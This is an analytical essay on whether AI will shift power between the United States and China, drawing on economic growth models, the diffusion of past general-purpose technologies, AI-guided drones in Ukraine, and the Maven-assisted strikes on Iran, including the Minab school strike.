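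The late nineteenth century is a better test. Germany dominated the new science-based industries, and by 1914 it made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. He also credits American colleges, which trained mechanical engineers in large numbers.

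In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs, but it never did. American businesses used computers across more of the economy, and American universities trained many more people to program them.

Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and each outcome has other possible causes. The United States had abundant resources and a huge domestic market, and Japan's growth collapsed after a property and share bubble burst around 1990. General-purpose technologies are also easier to identify in hindsight. Even so, Germany is a serious problem for the leading-sector explanation, because it led the most scientific industries of its time but did not become the most productive economy.

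Ding concludes that people overrate China. He found that China ranked about 14th on average in the 2020 Global Innovation Index's measures of innovation but about 47th in its measures of how widely technology spreads. He thinks the United States should worry less about guarding each breakthrough and more about getting ordinary businesses to use AI. If he is right, a seven-month lead in models hardly matters, because the contest will last for decades.

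### What electricity did for armed forces

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the same idea to military strength, using electricity as its case. Electricity improved many parts of an army or navy a little. Searchlights helped guard harbours at night, the telegraph helped generals move mass armies, and by 1914 crews on about half the ships in the British battle fleet could aim and fire their ship's big guns from one central position.

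People at the time expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who did more than almost anyone to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", but ten years later ships could hardly operate without it.

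Engineers built the first practical industrial generators in the 1870s, but electricity did not greatly raise factory productivity until the 1920s. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor saved little, because the motor still drove every machine through shafts and belts. Productivity rose when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers did not want people on land giving them orders at sea.

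Electricity also increased military strength indirectly, by letting factories make more. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Wartime spending caused most of that increase, but production on that scale depended on cheap power.

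Ding and Dafoe doubt Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI could narrow the gap between armed forces. They cite the contrast between Britain and Russia. Before 1914 the Russian army sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. But Russian companies relied on imported transformers and measuring instruments, which the war cut off. At the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned its marching orders by listening to its radio messages, and took about 100,000 prisoners.

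Russia was poorer than Britain, which might by itself explain its trouble with electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which need a much narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones, so it was much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical equipment. The check is helpful but not very strong, because it compares only two countries and Russian submarines depended on German engines.

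The submarines also show that a country far behind in a general-purpose technology can still build a particular weapon by concentrating on it. The Soviet Union later did this with missiles. The United States could therefore have a broad lead in AI while China matches it in the few weapons that China cares about most.

If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its main military effects would come around the 2050s, since the current wave of progress began in the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that adoption may be getting faster. Software can reach millions of users over existing networks, whereas electricity needed new wires and often new buildings. But much of the delay with electricity came from reorganising work, which an army adopting AI will also have to do.

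### Changes in what makes a state powerful

AI could also change what makes a state powerful. Before the Industrial Revolution, a state's military strength depended mostly on how many men it could arm. Afterwards it also depended on factories, steel and oil, so some states gained simply because they already had coal and iron. In *National Power After AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Daniels and Chang (2021) expect AI to cause a similar change.

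They name compute, data, AI engineers and organisations that can adapt to AI as new sources of power. They expect population to matter less, because machines will do more of the work of soldiers and analysts. Defence planners might one day count autonomous weapons and the domestic supply of AI chips as they once counted men of military age. This would weaken the advantage China gets from having about four times as many people as the United States, but it would also make China's ageing less of a problem.

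Daniels and Chang expect productive scientists and engineers to matter more, because AI multiplies what each of them can do. That shift does not clearly favour the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. If the past decade's trend continues, researchers based in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028.

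The goals of states may change as well. Conquest was one of the main ways for states to become richer until industrial technology let them grow by raising productivity at home. Daniels and Chang worry that AI will make political control cheaper. More than 1.5 per cent of East Germans worked for the secret police or served as its informers. The same share of China's population would be about 21 million people, and software that reads messages and camera footage could do much of their work. More speculatively, a government might spend its money on influencing foreign populations. China, for example, might decide that AI-generated propaganda was its best chance of absorbing Taiwan.

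If the sources of national power change, rankings based on the old ones become less reliable, and they were never very reliable. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its economic output, but it built a navy that could challenge the American one.

### How much faster a country would have to grow

If two economies start out equal and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 3, the first will be twice the size of the second after about ten and a half years (ln 2 / ln(1.10/1.03) ≈ 10.5). China grew at about 10 per cent a year for three decades while it was catching up, but no country at the technological frontier has ever done so.

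Most forecasts of AI's effect are much lower. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, collects them. They range from that of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years, through Goldman Sachs's to that of Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements. Another economist, Robin Hanson, considered AI that could do everything people can. The table applies these figures to two equal economies, with the leader getting the whole gain and its rival getting none. This assumption is very favourable to the shift claim.

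| Forecast | Effect on the leader's output | Time until the leader is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, highest figure | 1.6% more after ten years | About 440 years |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% more after ten years | About 100 years |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, lowest figure | 20% more after ten years | About 38 years |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, highest figure | 45% more after ten years | About 19 years |
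| Hanson | Growth of 45% a year, against 3% for the rival | About 2 years |

Investment in AI added 1.3 per cent to American output, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025, so the Council of Economic Advisers thinks the lowest forecasts are already wrong. But a data centre counts as output when a company builds it, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. The Council notes that the figure comes before any gain in productivity.

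China's economy still grows faster than that of the United States, at an official 5 per cent in 2025 against a little over 2 per cent. The 7 per cent rise that Goldman Sachs forecasts over ten years would add only about 0.7 percentage points a year to US growth, so the US economy would still grow more slowly than China's even if China gained nothing from AI. The Council expects Chinese growth to keep slowing, which would help the United States more than the gain from AI.

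A larger economy does not always produce stronger armed forces. The United States had been the world's largest economy for decades by 1914, but its regular army had fewer than 100,000 soldiers. A state that falls behind economically can also spend a larger share of its output on defence. China spends roughly 1.7 per cent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, while the Soviet Union spent more than 10 per cent for much of the Cold War. If AI doubled the American economy relative to China's, China could keep the ratio of military budgets the same by raising its share to 3.4 per cent, about the share the United States spends now.

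### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Only Hanson's case would produce a gap too large for a rival to close by spending more. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, repeats the conclusion that AI able to do all human tasks would bring explosive growth, but leaves such AI out of its analysis. Tom Davidson examines such AI in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asking whether economic growth alone could give the country leading in AI a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival.

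Today, a country cannot quickly turn its output into more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend its output on chips and robots to use as workers, then spend the extra output they produce on more chips and robots. Davidson expects this loop to make growth accelerate. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant.

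Suppose economy A has a size of 3, economy B has a size of 2, and k is 0.01. At first, A grows by 3 per cent a year and B by 2 per cent. After 25 years, A is at 12 and B is at 4. After 30 years, A is at 30 and B is at 5, so A has gone from one and a half times B's size to six times. The formula makes A infinitely large soon after year 33, so it can describe only part of the process. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

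Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest on its own. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. He presumably means an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times a quarter is more than the whole world's output.

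That comparison looks too generous. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share rose eightfold only if measured from 1500. From 1700 to 1870 it roughly tripled, from 3 per cent to 9. Tripling the American ratio would give the United States exactly half of world output, which is not quite enough. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so a bloc is a more plausible candidate than a single country.

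Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI would need factories, materials and workers, and most of these are abroad. He imagines American AI teaching workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. American companies would compete to make such deals. To keep its lead, the US government would have to forbid profitable sales and accept slower growth for a while. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

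A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks would stop once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. That may stop spies, but if a company sells robots abroad, its customers can still take them apart to learn how they work.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a model built at RAND of when such a lead would grow and when it would fade. In the model, the leader uses its better AI more widely, learns from that use, and spends the extra income on more hardware, while the follower copies and invests. If the leader's reinvestment widened its advantage by 10 per cent a year and copying reduced it by 15 per cent, the lead would fade. If copying reduced it by only 5 per cent, the lead would double in about 14 years. Both outcomes occurred across thousands of simulations with different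 assumptions. Self-improving AI was enough to produce lasting dominance but was not necessary for it. The follower did best by acting early, while the gap was small.

The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly. Current AI is far from that, even in programming, where it is most advanced.

### What slows the gain

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who used every kind of tool, including agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180 per cent more changes. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software.

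The gain shrinks because people still have to review the code, decide what to build and get it ready for users. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. It would be zero if neither could replace the other at all and infinite if they were perfect substitutes.

An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and human effort limits how much extra code can raise output. If code C and human effort H count equally and both start at 1, output equals ((C⁻³ + H⁻³)/2)^(−1/3). Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. Any further gain requires more human effort or AI that takes over the later steps as well.

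The number of new apps rose in several large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit. The bottleneck may also ease. The earliest tools, which only completed lines of code, raised releases by about 10 per cent, and newer AI has raised them by more.

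Weapons take longer to produce than software, and less of the work is done on a computer. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that major weapons programmes are expected to take almost 12 years to deliver even an initial capability. If design and programming take up a quarter of that time and AI makes them ten times faster, the programme still lasts more than nine years. Most of the remaining time goes on budgets, contracts, testing and building factories, which a government could speed up without AI.

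Economies also take time to benefit from new technology. The Council of Economic Advisers points out that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that businesses had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. RAND suggests that AI, like earlier transformational technologies, may take time to have its full effect.

### The United States and China compared

Comparisons of the two countries give very different results depending on whether they measure AI or physical production.

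| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Share of new code written with AI, early 2025 | 29% | 12% |
| Electricity generated, 2025 | About 4,400 TWh | More than 10,000 TWh |
| Generating capacity added, 2024 | About 50 GW | About 430 GW |
| Share of world manufacturing, 2023 | About 17% | About 28% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 |

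The figures for code come from a study in *Science*, which the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* summarises. They probably exaggerate the American lead in adoption, because the researchers studied code on GitHub, which many Chinese companies do not use. The figures are also from early 2025, which is a long time ago in AI. The study found that experienced programmers gained the most from AI, although inexperienced ones used it the most. That fits Ding's view that a country's skills limit what it gets from a technology.

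China's record with robots counts against Ding's view that the country is bad at spreading technology. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed more industrial robots in 2024 than the rest of the world combined. Its government also wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, although officials could define those terms loosely enough to meet almost any target. China may spread technology well among large factories but less well among small firms and services, which employ most people.

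Electricity limits AI in the United States more than in China. If the 56 gigawatts of American data centres ran at full power all year, they would use about 490 terawatt-hours, or 11 per cent of the country's electricity. China's 24 gigawatts would use about 2 per cent of its electricity. China can add power stations much faster, even allowing for most of its new capacity being solar, which produces nothing at night. But it lacks the chips to use that electricity for AI.

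The United States has lost much of its strength in manufacturing relative to other countries. It had about half of the world's manufacturing capacity after the Second World War, according to SCSP, a US technology and national security think tank. It now trails China in technology-intensive production and is losing market share in machinery, batteries, medicines and ships. According to an analysis reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026), China processes 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and makes more steel than all other countries combined. But China has no certified commercial jet engine in service, and the best machine tools come from Japan and Europe.

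How much this matters depends on how long a war lasts. In a short war, each side fights with what it already has, and a lead in AI could help the United States use its weapons better. In a long war, each side has to replace what it loses. American AI might design a better ship in a week, but the United States would still need shipyards to build it. China builds more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, while the United States builds well under 1 per cent.

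The case that AI could quickly add to national strength also depends on physical production, because the extra workers in Davidson's loop include robots, which have to be manufactured. China already makes and installs more robots than any other country and has more electricity to run them. If the United States reached AGI first and China followed within a year or so, China might still grow faster. Davidson similarly thinks that China could pass half of world output if it led in AI and superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out.

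## What AI has changed on the battlefield

Armed forces have used AI heavily in two recent wars, so there is direct evidence on whether it makes them stronger. Most of it comes from Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022, and the rest comes from the US and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

### What armies use AI for

AI speeds up the search for targets. Drones, satellites and radio receivers collect far more material than analysts can review, and software can pick out what looks like a tank or a command post and rank the results for a commander. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, reports that AI replaces 99 per cent of the human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. Software on drones can now recognise targets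 from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres.

AI guidance makes drones more accurate. The most common drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which is small and cheap and is steered by a soldier watching video from its camera. The enemy can jam its radio link with noise. With AI guidance, the soldier picks a target on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then tracks that part of the picture and steers the drone towards it, so the drone can still hit the target if the link fails.

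AI also speeds up planning. A 2025 report on AI in military staffs, reposted by The Republic of Agora, found that small teams working with AI produced more workable options in less time than larger traditional staffs. It also warned that officers must be able to audit the AI's suggestions and take over when networks fail. More options help only if commanders choose well among them, which is harder to measure.

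In logistics, AI could let an army use more of its weapons at once. Suppose an army has 100 vehicles and 60 of them work on a given day. If software that predicts breakdowns raises that to 70, the army has a sixth more working vehicles without buying any. There is much less public evidence on logistics than on drones, though Ukraine also uses uncrewed ground vehicles to carry supplies.

Cyber operations have long suffered from a shortage of experts. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that this shortage is the main reason cyberattacks have not had strategic results, and that AI will relieve it. CNAS (2025) adds that attackers have to plan and coordinate such operations far in advance, which makes them hard to use in a war where conditions keep changing. An AI that could carry out an entire operation would let one country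 run many more attacks at once.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If each attempt is independent, those rates imply that a hit used to take five to ten drones on average and now takes about 1.3. This roughly matches CSIS's finding that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine.

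One Ukrainian company mass-produces guidance modules for $50 to $100 each, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. If a $75 module raises the hit rate of a $500 drone from 15 to 75 per cent, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to under $800.

These hit rates come from people who make or use the drones, not from a controlled trial. Crews may save the guided drones for targets that suit them, and a hit can mean landing reasonably close to a chosen spot rather than on it. CSIS also describes success as three to four times more likely, but the midpoints of its ranges imply five times. The gain is probably large, but the exact figure is unreliable.

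About one in 200 of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance in 2024, when the country began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and built nearly 2 million drones in all. As late as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, published a paper titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance spread widely among FPV drones in 2025 and then among larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. That spring, the larger drones began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front.

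AI still performs only some battlefield tasks. A Ukrainian programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* lists tracking, assisted navigation and final guidance as the current capabilities. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines remotely.

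Russia has countered jamming without AI by using drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. These drones have no radio link to jam, but they have to carry the cable and can fly only as far as it reaches. Russia was the first to use them in large numbers, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy journal. It has also built mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another. Ukraine has responded to faster Russian drones with faster interceptors, some of which use AI to steer in the last seconds of flight.

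Copying limits how long either side can keep an advantage. CSIS found that an enemy can replicate a drone's hardware within weeks, while encrypted software takes much longer to reproduce. Russia is also developing its own AI-guided drones, as *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes.

The American lead in compute matters little for these drones. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets and run them on cheap chips that Russia can also get. A country with a seventh of its rival's data-centre capacity could build as many such drones as its factories allowed. Compute matters more for planning, cyber operations and sorting intelligence, where armed forces can use large models and run many copies of them.

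### The movement of the front

Better drones did not move the front much for most of the war. Then in April 2026 Russia lost a net 116 square kilometres, its first monthly net loss since the summer of 2023, according to *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and a New Phase of the War* (Barros and Stepanenko, 2026). In October, by ISW's count, Russian forces took or consolidated about 140 square kilometres and lost 167 (Первак, *Війська РФ втрачають позиції на полі бою другий місяць поспіль*, in Ukrainian). ISW concluded that Russia had lost the initiative across the whole theatre, according to *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (NV, 2026).

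Counts for November differ even on which side gained ground. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) uses ISW's figures and gives Russia a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres. *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) reports that Ukraine retook 88 square kilometres and that Russia lost ground on balance. Small groups of soldiers slip past each other along much of the front, so who holds a piece of land is partly a matter of judgement.

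All these changes are small compared with the roughly 115,000 square kilometres of Ukraine that Russia occupies. At April's rate, Ukraine would need more than 80 years to recover that territory.

Russian casualties per square mile taken have changed more than the front line has. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO Part Three* (2026) cites Ukrainian sources who put the rate at 120 to 160 in 2025 and say it had doubled by spring 2026. Ukraine's General Staff claims 68,104 Russians were killed or seriously wounded in November, when Russia took or consolidated about 76 square miles, or about 900 casualties per square mile. The casualty figures are all Ukrainian and the methods may differ, so the trend is more believable than the exact numbers.

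It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Barros and Stepanenko credit better planning, more strikes on Russian rear areas, superiority in small drones and a limited return of armoured attacks. Russia also lost access to the Starlink satellite network early in 2026, and by some accounts it has been losing soldiers faster than it recruits them. AI guidance contributed to the strikes on rear areas, but Ukraine also had far more drones than before. Some officials in Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026) credit "robots" with the improvement, but they may mostly be describing machines that people steer.

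### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The US military's main AI system for targeting is Maven, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other reports on one screen and suggests targets. According to press reports, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

Working at that speed saves a lot of labour. If an analyst needs two hours to check a target properly, checking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 250 people. But armed forces usually prepare many of their targets before a war starts, so the total doesn't show how many Maven found that day. The supply of aircraft, missiles and crews also limited the pace.

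Iran still fought back after the strikes. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) describes Iranian attacks with large numbers of Shahed drones on US forces and on the infrastructure of US allies across the Middle East. A Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, so a defender can shoot down every drone and still run short of money or missiles. Zagorodnyuk, who was Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, notes that methods Ukraine developed against Russian Shaheds now help protect some US bases.

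A count of targets is also a poor measure of what the campaign achieved politically. AI made the United States faster at destroying targets, which it already did very well. Destroying a radar or a launcher weakens Iran's forces, but it does not make Iran's government accept American terms, and a government that can still hit bases and oil facilities has a reason to hold out. Weisiger illustrates the general point with Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had more than enough military power but still could not establish the kind of government it wanted.

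### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. At least 123 children died, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

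The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the available accounts come from officials who spoke to the press. They describe outdated intelligence that nobody corrected. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the American coverage, US intelligence had listed the school site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

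The same officials say that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. Erfan's summary also mentions staffing cuts, including at the office that works to protect civilians. President Trump publicly blamed Iran.

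The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Both accounts can be true, but a person adds little protection if they have a minute or two to approve a recommendation and assume the software has already checked the evidence.

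Mistakes like this can happen without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and blamed outdated maps and databases. AI adds to the danger by increasing the number of strikes without correcting the records used to choose targets. If one record in 1,000 is badly wrong, an air force that hits 50 targets a day would make such a mistake about once every three weeks. At 1,000 targets a day, it would make about one a day.

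Minab is therefore evidence that AI does not make armed forces more accurate in every sense. Guidance took the missiles to the chosen points, but choosing the right points depends on intelligence. AI can search intelligence much faster than people can, but it cannot improve intelligence that nobody has updated. In a war with a great power such as China, the same weakness could set back American military operations, because China would have strong reason to plant false information for an American system to find.

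### What the two wars show about great powers

The war in Ukraine is the better guide to a war between the United States and China, because Russia and Ukraine are both competent, use similar technology and adapt within weeks. But they are fighting on land, where cheap drones can reach supply routes. A war over Taiwan would take place mostly at sea and in the air, and American forces would have to cross thousands of kilometres of ocean. FPV drones with a range of a few dozen kilometres would be useful on Taiwan's beaches, but they would do little for a ship east of the Philippines.

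Ukraine has about a quarter of Russia's population and a much smaller economy, yet it has stopped the Russian advance with a great deal of Western help. That suggests cheap AI can help a weaker state defend itself, which changes the military balance by reducing a stronger state's advantage.

The war on Iran, like the 1991 Gulf War, shows what a very advanced force can do to a much weaker one. Both wars create a danger of expecting similar results against a stronger opponent. China has far better air defences than Iran, more ways to attack the satellites and networks that Maven depends on, and comparable software of its own.

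Russia, Israel and the United States have nuclear weapons, but Ukraine and Iran do not, so no two nuclear powers have fought each other directly in these wars. The wars are good evidence that AI can make forces more effective, but they provide almost no evidence about whether that effectiveness would let one nuclear power coerce another.

### The sceptics' argument

Weisiger's argument against easy victories begins with the limits of prediction. Suppose an attacker can use either of two roads and the defender can guard only one. The attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time on an unguarded road and 30 per cent of the time on a guarded one. If the defender tosses a coin to decide which road to guard, the attacker succeeds 60 per cent of the time on either road. Even a brilliant AI strategist cannot improve those odds, because it cannot predict the coin toss.

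AI could still help this attacker in other ways. Better weapons might raise its chance of success on the guarded road from 30 to 50 per cent, which would lift its average chance to 70 per cent. A drone that showed which road was guarded would lift the average to 90 per cent. Weisiger is right about prediction, but the attacker gains more from seeing what the enemy has already done, and being unpredictable doesn't protect the enemy from that.

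Real campaigns involve risks that intelligence cannot remove. Weisiger's example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on sending the main attack through the Ardennes forest while the Allies looked north. If French and British generals had noticed sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AI might have found the same plan, but it would have been just as risky.

Troops spread out, hide and give up ground slowly when the enemy can see and strike almost anything. Weisiger argues that no amount of intelligence lets an attacker break through a well-prepared defence without heavy losses. Each new weapon becomes the enemy's main target, so an army that relies on AI-guided machines has to keep replacing them, and factory output limits what its software can do. He adds that a new military AI would probably have blind spots that an enemy could find. Foreign Policy (2026)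 warns that large language models fail in unfamiliar ways and are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation.

Weisiger points out that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber capability against Ukraine but never disabled Ukrainian society. This evidence is weaker than it was, because for most of the war Russia did not have AI that could carry out long attacks by itself. An AI also has no reliable way into a system with no connection to outside networks. This remains a strong objection for the most sensitive equipment, but power companies, ports and railways depend on many connected computers.

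Stephen Biddle, whose work on the Gulf War stressed the skill of armies, applied a similar argument to Ukraine. In *Back In the Trenches*, Biddle (2023) accepts that the tools are sometimes new but finds the results mostly familiar, because both sides quickly adopted countermeasures. In a longer copy of the essay posted by Vandenbroeck, Biddle distinguishes a weapon's potential lethality from its actual lethality against an enemy who has adapted, and finds that actual lethality is little different from earlier wars and sometimes lower. In 1943, for example, Germany lost more tanks than it had owned when the year began, so the heavy tank losses often cited as evidence of a revolution are not unprecedented.

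Enemy adaptation can reduce the gain from AI-guided drones without eliminating it. If AI guidance raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, but the enemy's nets and interceptors then stop half of the drones that would have hit, the rate falls to about 38 per cent, which is two and a half times the original rate instead of the expected five.

Biddle wrote before AI guidance was common. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) reached a similar conclusion, partly because people still piloted most drones, few drones worked in networks, and their small size kept their effects local. All of these conditions have since changed somewhat. Still, the front barely moved in the two years after Biddle's essay while both sides built millions of drones, roughly as he would have expected.

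### The case for a revolution

Zagorodnyuk argues that a military revolution happens when new technology makes established ways of fighting unreliable. He thinks drones have done this to two of them. Armies can no longer mass forces for an attack, because drones spot and hit them before they arrive. Air forces can no longer protect troops by defeating enemy aircraft, because small drones keep flying at low altitude no matter who controls the sky above them.

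He reports that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's forces and inflict more than 80 per cent of enemy casualties. If so, a person in a drone unit causes, on average, about 16 times as many casualties as a person in the rest of the force. This somewhat overstates the drones' advantage, since the rest of the force includes drivers, medics and the infantry who hold the line that the drones defend.

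A weapon can revolutionize warfare even if armies adapt to it. Russian attackers now advance in groups of a few soldiers, which limits the losses any one drone can cause. But groups this small cannot break through a front and advance 50 kilometres beyond it. Biddle measures a weapon by the losses it causes, which leaves out the attacks that commanders no longer attempt. A weapon could kill fewer people than artillery did in 1943 and still have changed what armies can do.

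AI has contributed less to this revolution than cheap drones have. Zagorodnyuk himself is cautious about autonomy and says that most of the intelligence in drone warfare is still human. Some of the strongest claims come from people with a commercial interest. The Insider's *General AI* reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose company supplies AI drones to Ukraine, calls the war one of the largest revolutions in military history.

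A revolution in how armies fight won't change which great power is stronger if both sides adopt the new methods at about the same speed. Zagorodnyuk and Weisiger reach different conclusions, but both think the advantage goes to whoever adapts and resupplies fastest.

### Mass or quality

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), RAND's fullest study of the subject, concludes that AI favours the side with greater numbers. It advises the US military to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them.

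The argument about numbers rests on a model of attrition from the First World War, the Lanchester square law. Each side loses aircraft at a rate that depends on how many enemy aircraft are shooting and how good they are, so a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives RAND's example of 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, against 950 cheap ones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap force's is 950², or 902,500, so the cheap force wins with about 300 aircraft left.

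Robotic fighters may also cost less than crewed ones. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, partly because the robotic fighter has no pilot to train or protect, so 950 robotic fighters cost about as much as 200 J-20s. Without AI, an air force with 950 fighters would also need 950 pilots.

The result depends on the strong assumption that every aircraft can shoot at the enemy at the same time. If distance or geography lets only a few fight at once, strength is closer to quality multiplied by numbers. The excellent jets then win easily, with a strength of 2,700 against 950 for the cheap aircraft. Cheap aircraft also usually have shorter range and worse sensors, so over the Pacific many of the 950 might never reach the fight. The case for mass is therefore stronger at the front in Ukraine or off the coast of Taiwan than over the open ocean.

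If numbers of weapons do decide wars, a lead in AI would be less useful to the United States than a lead in manufacturing. China makes far more industrial goods than the United States, including most of the world's small drones and their parts, and it has already banned the sale of some of those parts to Ukraine. American software could make each drone better, but a software lead of a few months would have to outweigh China's much larger lead in production.

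### Attack or defence

On land, AI and drones have so far favoured the defender, because a soldier under cover is harder to find than one crossing a field. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defences even stronger. Zagorodnyuk agrees that the present phase favours defence, unlike earlier military revolutions that helped attackers concentrate their forces.

The defender's advantage depends heavily on supplies. A defender can hide from FPV drones near the front, but fuel and ammunition still have to arrive by road. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that moving depots further back may not help, because medium-range drones can wait along the roads and attack convoys. AI guidance makes such attacks possible where radio links are poor. If Russia has recently lost ground mainly because of supply problems, the defender's advantage may last only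 while both sides can supply their troops.

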